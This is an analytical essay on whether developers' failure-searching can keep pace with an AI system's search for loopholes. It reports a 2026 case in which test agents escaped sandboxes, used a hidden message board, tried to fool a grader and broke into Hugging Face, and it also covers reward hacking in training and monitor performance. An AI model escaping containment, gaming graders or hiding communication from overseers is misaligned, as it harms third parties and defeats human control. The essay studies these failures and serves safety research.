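# Can developers' search for failures offset an AI system's search for unforeseen states?

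## Why would unforeseen states favour AI failure, and what is the reply?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. One of its oldest difficulties is that developers cannot list in advance everything a system might do. They write an objective, add limits, run tests, and release the system into a world with many situations they never thought about. An *unforeseen state* is a situation or course of action the developers did not consider when setting the objective, limits or tests.

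A well-known argument for AI risk holds that the unforeseen states an optimising system reaches will tend to be bad, rather than a random mix of good, bad and unimportant ones. This is because the system selects states that score highly, and high scores that nobody planned for tend to come from states that nobody wanted. The usual reply is that developers search too. They attack their own systems, retrain them on the failures, and increasingly use other AI models to find more.

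### How selecting for a score finds loopholes

*Optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes optimisation as a search through a large space of possibilities that hits small, improbable targets. It measures the strength of the search in bits, as log₂(1/p), where p is the chance that a random try would do at least as well. A one-in-a-million solution represents 19.9 bits. *Optimisation pressure*, or search pressure, is the general term for how strongly a process selects the actions or states that score highest on its objective.

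Suppose a firm wants happier customers and gives an AI system the task of reducing the number of open complaints. The designer thinks of hiring support staff, repairing the faulty product, writing clearer instructions and offering refunds. All four would lower the count and please customers, so the designer concludes that the count is a good objective. The system compares ten thousand possible actions, one of which is to move the complaint form to a page that no customer will find. That action gets the top score because it brings the count to zero, but it doesn't make customers happier.

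Suppose ten of the ten thousand actions are loopholes of this kind. Picking at random would find a loophole once in a thousand tries on average, while picking the top scorer finds one every time, provided the loopholes outscore honest work. Picking the best of four options amounts to about 2 bits of selection, and picking the best of ten thousand to about 13.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a page in an online reference work on alignment, describes the same structure in symbols. A programmer considers a set of policies Π_N and finds that π₁ scores highest on the objective U. The programmer also judges π₁ good by V, the standard that matters, and so builds a system to maximise U. But the system searches a wider set, Π_M, and this set contains a policy π₀ with a higher expected U and a much lower V. Arbital's example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber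 suggested that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that the AI could score far better by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

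1. Developers foresee only part of the space of things a system could do.
2. A strong optimiser searches more of that space than the developers did.
3. In the part they did not foresee, the highest-scoring states tend to violate requirements that nobody wrote into the objective.
4. So the surprises that a strong optimiser turns up do not split evenly between good and bad. They lean towards bad.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and Arbital adds a psychological reason to think that the options designers overlook are disproportionately ones they would hate. People asked how to produce smiles look for normal ways that they would like, and skip the weird, worthless ones.

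The second premise is easier to doubt. Training can optimise a model heavily for a score without producing a model that plans to raise that score. A language model trained to predict text, for example, does not look for text that is easier to predict. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because the training process is also a search. If an unintended behaviour earns reward during training, training will strengthen it whether or not the model has any goal. *The system's search* therefore covers both the actions a system selects and the behaviours that training selects for it. Scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called *reward hacking*. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews the literature on reward hacking and attributes the gap between measured and true quality to the proxy, the measurable stand-in for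 what people want, rather than to the optimiser's intent.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, for which there is a formal case. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The state of the world is a list of n features. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy counts only k. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. In this model, fully maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because as long as an uncounted feature can be reduced further, the optimiser can trade it for more of a counted one.

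That does not yet prove harm, as Neth's own example shows. Let the features be happiness, x, and beauty, y, let true value be x + y, and let the resource limit be 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best reachable state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. Neth therefore adds a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and that every reachable state in which that feature hits its minimum is worse than today. Things like human freedom look like good candidates for such a feature. Under that condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than it was at the start, though the theorem concerns the limit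 of the process and gives no rate.

Statistically, whether more search helps depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. If a score is the sum of true value and error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the highest-scoring of four options has a true value about 0.7 standard deviations above average, and the highest-scoring of ten thousand about 2.7. The error in the winning score grows just as fast, but the extra search still finds a better option, so premise 3 fails. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier, meaning that extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values. (Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.) Loopholes produce errors of this kind, because they are rare and score far above their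 true value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found experimental evidence of a turning point when they optimised against a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, the proxy score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. A second, fixed reward model stood in for human judges to measure "true performance", so applying the result to deployed systems is partly an assumption. Moderate optimisation did help, which is consistent with theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that for any smaller amount, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent beats the status quo. *How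 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such mechanisms are not universal, since some proxies remain reliable and stronger optimisation does not always hurt.

So premise 3 is a tendency that depends on strong pressure, a rich set of options, and an objective that leaves out something people care about.

### Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy

Two further ideas explain why developers cannot simply forbid the bad options they think of.

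*Edge instantiation* is the hypothesis that the maximum of most objectives lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, where the result looks bizarre to the people who wrote the objective. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's early proposal to have AIs make humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that the real maximum would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. The result is extreme because the optimiser has to make each smile as small as possible to get the most smiles out of a fixed amount of matter, not because the objective was loosely worded.

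The page's second illustration borrows from the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace because its objective gives a higher score for more water. The designer adds a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms. The agent moves less than that to build other agents, which flood the workplace. The designer then changes the objective so that four buckets get the maximum score of 1. Now the agent makes copies of itself to refill the cauldron repeatedly, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

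Those failed repairs follow a pattern called *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which developers penalise one bad option and the next-best option is often a close neighbour that just escapes the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for heroin. It switches to cocaine, so they penalise all prohibited drugs, and it begins research on a new drug that isn't on any list. When they ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After the last patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well, until it becomes too capable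 for anyone to edit and finds that it can alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Arbital gives three necessary conditions for expecting this: the system is running a search that can find a substitute for whatever developers block, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes, and the developers lack an exact definition of what they value there. Noughts and crosses does not meet these conditions, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is a disguised centre. The essay *Security Mindset* describes a similar problem in software security, where blacklists cover only known attacks and an intelligent adversary finds one that is not listed.

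All this assumes a system that maximises an explicit objective with added penalties. In the comments on the Arbital page, a reader named Paul objects that such a design "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so sensible developers are unlikely to build it. Yudkowsky argues that advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich domain, whatever their designers call them. The thought experiments cannot settle this, but documented cases of systems finding routes that their developers missed are more direct evidence.

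### The reply

The strongest short reply is that developers are optimisers too. Before and after release, they use both people and machines to search for the states they are accused of overlooking, without waiting for the system to reach them. Once they find such a state, it is no longer unforeseen.

Developers search for failures in several ways. *Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures. In *adversarial training*, developers take inputs that made a model, or a similar model, fail and train the model to handle them properly. In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for unwanted goals or habits in a model, including ones nobody named in advance. In *AI-assisted oversight*, the overseer (whoever or whatever judges a system's behaviour) gets help from AI models that check, criticise or explain what the system did.

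The argument's own literature gives the reply some support. Yudkowsky found the flaw in Schmidhuber's objective during a question session. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes a similar case involving AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter expected the creators to steer AIXI by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay saw that AIXI would score higher by seizing the signal. In both cases, someone found the unforeseen maximum by analysing the design before anyone had built the system. Someone who searches for failures may therefore easily find a state that a designer overlooked.

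But in neither case did the proposer find it. Arbital suggests that people flinch from searching hard for problems in their own designs, and recommends outside scrutiny. A dialogue published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that many programmers manage "ordinary paranoia", the easier half of security thinking, but overestimate their safety because they lack the other half. However, Rohin, a participant in the LessWrong discussion *useful does not mean secure*, hopes that AI systems will first fail in ways that fall short of catastrophe, and that developers will learn from those failures where to look.

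The reply can claim three quite different things, and people who use it do not always say which.

Even if the developers' search were as strong as the system's, that would not be enough for safety. According to Arbital, a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands, while a security engineer needs a design that every available attack fails to break, and surviving all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that the design will survive the next. Two equally strong searches will each find things the other missed, and one flaw the developers miss may be enough to cause disaster.

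The reply may claim that the developers' search exceeds the system's, so that they usually reach the dangerous states first. This would answer the argument if the margin were large and the repairs held. This claim is also the most vulnerable to progress in AI, because a more capable system searches a larger space. Who finds a flaw first also depends on timing, computing power and how much the two searches overlap.

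The reply may instead claim only that the developers' search *weakens* the argument. This version is by far the easiest to defend, because it requires only that the developers found and fixed some flaws before the system would have reached them, without merely moving the problem to a neighbouring state. It implies that risk estimates that ignore this search are too high, but leaves open whether the correction is large or trivial.

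### Outside attackers and the system's own search

Most measurements of defensive search concern an outside attacker, a person or program that tries to make a system misbehave. In a jailbreak, for example, a user words a request so that a chatbot gives help it should refuse. The attacker supplies the optimisation pressure and searches over inputs, with failure as the goal. In the argument from unforeseen states, the pressure comes from the system or its training, the search runs over actions and behaviours, and failure is a by-product of a high score.

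One participant in *useful does not mean secure* relays the researcher Scott Garrabrant's view that the trouble comes from optimisation that finds loopholes and produces extreme states, with or without an adversary. Defences against both outside attackers and the system's own search therefore have to hold in conditions that ordinary use never reaches. This makes data on outside attacks relevant, but they can overstate or understate the danger. A successful attack shows that a bad output exists, though the model might never produce it unprompted. If an attack fails, only the inputs tried have been ruled out, and the system could still form a dangerous plan while doing its ordinary job.

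Testers at the firm with the complaints might send the system thousands of hostile messages to provoke it into insulting customers, and over several rounds of training they might cut the success rate of these attacks from 30% to 1%. The system could still hide the complaint form on the website the following week, because its objective had always favoured doing so and none of the testers' messages had pushed it that way. To test for that failure directly, the firm would have to let the system pursue a low complaint count in a realistic setting, with control of the website, and watch what it did.

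## Have AI systems found routes their developers missed?

AI systems have found routes their developers missed. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Two long accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the three learned from six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

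The agents were trying to score well on a test, and no outside attacker was involved, so the incident bears on the argument from unforeseen states directly rather than by analogy.

### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent software with a specified vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact other agents. But the agents shared one internal service, from which they could install software packages.

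Some of them noticed that they could leave notes for each other on that service. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them joined the improvised message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They found previously unknown flaws in the service, used them to reach the internet, and collected login credentials that other people had left exposed there. With those credentials and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

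Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks.

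The Hugging Face break-in doesn't quite fit the usual argument, in which a system ends up in a bad state because that state scores best. As far as anyone has found, the break-in earned no points. It was a by-product of the system's search for a high score, which relied on a wrong guess about the scoring. A developer who had listed every high-scoring loophole in ExploitGym would have found the calculated flag but missed the attack.

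The search was so intense partly because many of the tasks were broken, so agents could score on them only through a loophole. OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If both figures are right, models must have reached some of the recorded "correct" answers by unintended routes.

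The finding about motive is uncertain. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, though all the faked calls they found were small tests. Still, the broad finding draws on the agents' own written reasoning, in which they were often very explicit about wanting to trick the grader.

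### What had OpenAI looked for?

OpenAI had network controls because it had foreseen that an agent might try to leave its sandbox. It had already seen agents do so.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on links it could not open. It tried to get outside through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file, and others soon found the notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team spotted them. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

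On 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused the service to fail. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and reported the flaw to the vendor. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. They now left messages in folder names rather than in text files, as they had before. This closely resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern. Training may have helped them do this, since OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the earlier message board was active.

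Most elements of the incident therefore had precedents. OpenAI had described reward hacking a decade ago, and its agents had been getting out of sandboxes since May. The newest element was the scale of the cooperation. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The June investigation had even found the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The inaction matters more for the reply that developers also search for failures, because finding one offsets nothing if the run continues afterwards or the repair lasts only two days.

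Hugging Face, not OpenAI, caught and contained the breach, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's infrastructure prompted a separate investigation, and a day later the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

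OpenAI had a monitoring system that might have helped. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that by March one model was reviewing the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sending suspicious cases to people. But OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour on the ExploitGym evaluations, so the agents it had asked to hack things had less supervision than those doing office work.

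### Cheating in training and in measurement

After the incident, OpenAI used AI tools to review millions of records from training and testing. It found that the models had been learning to cheat for some time.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy and submitted the original code as its own work. This earned a reward in training, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment until it found a way to take full control of the machine, then changed the time stamp directly, which also earned a reward.

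OpenAI found that cheating of this kind rose over the training runs behind the incident, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure rose in one of the runs it examined. These are clear examples of a training process finding routes that nobody intended, though the failures were of a known kind. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It discovered these patterns only when the attack prompted it to look.

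Cheating also distorts the measurements that developers use to judge how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. A developer who wants to match its testing to the model's capability would plan very different tests depending on which estimate it used.

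The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models try to cheat. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the institute's figures as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the constraint it went on to violate. Two earlier OpenAI models cheated most often by attacking a system other than the assigned target, so testers had already recorded a small version of the Hugging Face attack as a routine finding. The rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and come from tests that give a model unusual freedom to hack, so they shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

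### Would better monitoring have caught it?

In its August report, OpenAI said that the monitoring it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a post on 29 October, it gave a more precise figure after replaying the recorded activity with its strengthened monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same post, notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

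The replay is decent evidence that a monitor could have picked out the signs in the record in time. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. The replay suggests that OpenAI mainly needed to run monitors where it had not been running them, rather than invent a new way to detect misbehaviour.

However, I would not use the 30 hours to predict how well the monitors will do next time. OpenAI says that it used hindsight to improve its detection of the behaviours seen in the incident, at least for its retrospective reviews. If it improved the monitors in the same way, they should catch this incident, but we don't know how they would do on a different one. The agents in the recordings also could not react to being watched. A model that recognises a test or a monitor may change its behaviour, and these agents had already worked hard to disguise their transcripts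 from a grader they only imagined.

An alert also has to lead to action. People at OpenAI received one on 27 June, understood roughly what was happening, and let the evaluation continue. According to Diario TI, false alarms are frequent enough that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. It also reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

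The timing is also odd. OpenAI's chronology puts the agents' first internet access after the rebuild at just after midnight on 8 July, and the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server about 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that first access would have given more than three days' warning, so the replay presumably counts from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July. If so, the monitors may have had two days of earlier activity to work with.

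A case from September is a fairer test, because OpenAI had set up the monitors beforehand. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's alignment team reported that the model had contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

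OpenAI had spent the weeks since July restricting network access to prevent this kind of failure, but the model still found a misconfiguration that OpenAI had missed. This time, the company's own monitors discovered the escape while the run was still going. That is an improvement on July, but one success against such a similar failure is weak evidence that monitors would catch other kinds of failure.

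### Which failures become public?

All of these cases went through some selection before becoming public. Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, which would have made the July incident hard to keep quiet. A loophole that a tester finds and an engineer fixes the next day usually goes unreported. OpenAI says it has patched a "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, but it gives no list or count.

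It is very hard to estimate from incidents what share of flaws developers catch. Suppose one company's systems develop 1,000 flaws in a year and its testers catch 990, while another company's systems develop 50 and its testers catch 40. Each company's testers miss ten. If only those ten become public, the two companies' records look identical, even though the first catches 99% of its flaws and the second 80%.

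The public record probably makes developers look worse than they are at catching the failures they look for, because they only occasionally publish what they catch. Shortly before the Hugging Face news, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had kept trying to break out of its sandboxes, and thezvi credits the company with taking the model offline while developing new safeguards.

Reports also leave out failures that nobody has noticed. "Vast majority" refers to the reward hacks that OpenAI observed, which until the summer did not include the rising rates of cheating and probing in its own training runs. Outside investigators could not fill this gap, because the terms of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that in July, just before the investigation began, METR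 had called for independent inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the causes.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents and found some, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. A miscommunication had left 141,006 test runs with open internet access, and in three of them a model hacked into a real company. In one of the three, the model realised that the target was real and stopped.

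Three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000, is the closest thing to an incident rate in any of these cases, and it counts only the intrusions that Anthropic's review found. It probably understates how often a more determined search would lead to an intrusion, since these models were given an opening by accident and had no particular reason to look for one.

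## What decides which side finds a flaw first?

The toy model below illustrates what affects the share of flaws that developers catch. That share can't be measured from incident reports. The model doesn't come from a published source, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

### A model of two searches

Suppose an AI system has some number of flaws, each of them a route to a bad outcome. The developers search first and fix everything they find. The system then searches what is left, and comes across flaws because they score well. For each flaw i, dᵢ is the number of times the developers' search would hit it on average, and aᵢ is the same number for the system's search. If hits come at random, the developers miss the flaw with probability e^(−dᵢ), and the system hits it at least once with probability 1 − e^(−aᵢ). Multiplying the two and adding up over all the flaws gives the expected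 number of surviving flaws that the system finds:

Σ (1 − e^(−aᵢ)) · e^(−dᵢ)

*Coverage* is the probability that the developers have already found a given flaw, which equals 1 − e^(−dᵢ). An average of one hit per flaw gives 63% coverage, an average of three gives 95%, and an average of ten gives more than 99.99%.

If there are a million flaws, each so obscure that a searcher hits it once in a billion hours, the system would find one flaw on average in a thousand hours of search. If the developers search for 100 million hours beforehand, a hundred thousand times as long, they find about 95,000 flaws. That is less than a tenth of the total, so the number of flaws the system can expect to find drops only from 1.0 to 0.9.

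If there were a hundred flaws, each taking 100,000 hours to hit, a thousand hours of system search would again find one on average. But if developers first searched for only a million hours, enough to hit every flaw ten times, the expected number of flaws the system finds would drop to about 0.00005.

Or there may be a single flaw that the system's search would hit once on average (a = 1) and the developers' methods cannot detect (d = 0). The system then has a 63% chance of finding it, however much the developers spend.

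The table gives the expected number of flaws the system finds in each case, along with two variations that matter further on.

| | A million obscure flaws | A hundred findable flaws | One flaw the developers cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer search | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Developers search first | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 0.63 |
| Both search at the same time | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Developers first, then 10,000 copies of the system for a year | 76,000 | 0.0045 | 1.0 |

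When developers search first, the ratio of their search effort to the system's is a hundred times higher in the million-flaw case than in the hundred-flaw case, yet the result is about 20,000 times worse. The difference comes from how long it takes to find a given flaw.

Blind spots matter just as much. If the developers' methods cannot detect one of the hundred findable flaws, the system's expected finds rise from 0.00005 to 0.01, and more searching with the same methods won't lower that number. Adding testers doesn't help if they all use the same tools and have the same idea of what a failure looks like. Blind spots are dangerous when they hide flaws that the system can easily reach. A blind spot that the system shares is harmless in this model, because aᵢ is then close to zero too.

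Bad repairs have a similar effect. If one fix in a hundred fails, the expected number of finds in the hundred-flaw case again rises to about 0.01. One such failed fix was OpenAI's rebuilt package service, which agents got through in less than two days.

The ratio of effort matters most when flaws range from obvious to almost undetectable. Suppose there are n flaws for every tenfold step in how easy they are to find, over a very wide range, and both sides find the same flaws easy. The expected number of flaws the system finds is then n · log₁₀(1 + A/D), where A and D are the hours of search by the system and the developers. With n = 1,000 and a thousand developer hours for every system hour, the system should find about 0.43 flaws. Ten times as much developer effort cuts this to 0.043, and ten times as much system effort brings it back to 0.43. Developers therefore get a steady return on extra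 effort, but they never get the sharp drop in risk seen in the hundred-flaw case, and they have to keep pace with the system.

### Anderson's argument

The million-flaw case follows an argument by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get its list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. Both search a large product, like Windows 2000, with a million bugs that each take a billion hours to show up. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

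Anderson says that after one year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug.

These figures contain an arithmetic error. At a billion hours per bug, Brian would have a 1% chance of finding any particular bug in ten million hours of testing, and would find about 10,000 in total. To find 100,000, he would need 100 million hours, the figure used in the model above. The error does not weaken Anderson's argument, because Brian does even worse with the ten million hours Anderson gives him.

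Anderson also says that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but at 10% a year the chance is about 65%. By then Paddy will have found around ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows about all of them is about 1%.

Brian has another problem, because finding a flaw helps only if someone has the time and the incentive to repair it. The model leaves this out by assuming that developers fix whatever they find. Anderson jokes that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would stop reading them. He argues more broadly that incentives often decide whether flaws get repaired, because the first product to market can win the whole market, which makes it rational for companies to ship early and fix security later.

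Anderson considers three ways Brian might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs a hundred volunteers to find one useful bug a year, but he still needs far less effort than Brian. Second, a single repair may remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might do for a whole family of memory errors. In the model, this removes flaws that nobody has found individually, so it can succeed where more testing would not. Third, developers could make the critical part of the system so small that Brian can find all its bugs. This turns the million-flaw case into something like the hundred-flaw case, but Anderson doubts that vendors would accept it, because it would make applications harder to develop.

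Anderson's example treats every bug as equally hard to find, which is unlikely. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) cites a related paper by Brady and colleagues, who argue that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. That fits a system whose bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find better than one with a million equally hidden bugs.

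How far this applies to AI depends on which case an AI system resembles. OpenAI's July incident does not look much like Anderson's example, because the agents kept returning to a weak point that OpenAI's staff had already found. But public incidents are more likely to involve easily found flaws than obscure ones, so this one is weak evidence of how many obscure flaws remain.

### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

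Software security offers some data on whether independent searchers find the same flaws. If they usually do, developers have a good chance of finding a flaw before someone else uses it. Rare overlap would make the million-flaw case more plausible.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines data from a private group that finds software vulnerabilities and writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The data cover more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. The share was under 1% over 90 days, and 40% when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years of data as one period.

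So in a typical year, everyone else's public work exposed only about one in 17 of the flaws that this one group held. Ablon and Bogart note that the overlap may be this small because flaws are so plentiful that searchers seldom find the same one, because each flaw is very hard to find, or both. They also suggest that private and public searchers look for different flaws with different methods. For example, automated testing that runs a program on many random inputs often finds different bugs from those a person finds by reading the code.

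In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap. They collected 2,679 vulnerability records from four software projects, almost all for flaws of high or critical severity, and counted how many flaws at least two different parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. The rate for the encryption library OpenSSL was 3.5%, but this represents only two flaws out of 57.

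Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret stock of flaws with the flaws that became public, while Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same bug to its developer. The first comparison is closer to the contest between developers and an AI system, because the two sides search for different reasons and by different methods, but its dataset is smaller and less transparent. Both studies cover people looking for bugs in ordinary software before modern AI tools were used in the search, so they apply to an AI system's search only by analogy.

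Herr and colleagues probably missed some overlap, because people have little reason to report a bug once a fix is public, and criminals have little reason to report one at any time. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them as the finder. However, some discoveries that look independent may not be, because when one researcher publishes several bugs in the same component, others know where to look.

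Their data also allow a rough check on whether all flaws are equally easy to find. If all Chrome flaws were, about 6% of the rediscovered ones would be expected to have been found three or more times by chance. The actual share was about 20%. For Android, the expected share was about 12% and the actual share about 30%. Researchers following each other's leads could account for some of the difference, but the simplest explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others.

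That is good news for developers about the easy flaws and bad news about the rest. In an unpublished simulation that Herr and colleagues cite, the rediscovery rate was 9% for immature software and under 1% for mature software, as one would expect if early testing removes the easy flaws. At Bugcrowd, a company that connects firms with bug hunters, the most severe bugs had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels. If AI failures follow this pattern, a developer's average coverage will overstate its coverage of the most severe failures.

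### What favours the developers?

Developers have much more control over an AI model than Brian had over Paddy. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They note that a parent or employer can only talk, reward and punish, without access to the other person's mind, while developers can read and change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, gradient descent works out how each weight should change to improve the output, and changes it directly.

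Developers can also reset a model to an earlier state and rerun the same situation with one detail changed. The reset model remembers nothing of the earlier run, whereas a human attacker learns from every failed attempt. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, and a copy told to look for loopholes will probably look in many of the same places as the original. This gives developers more coverage where the system is likely to search. Belrose argues that even developers who could influence a model only through its instructions would be better off than people trying to control other people, because they can run many controlled experiments.

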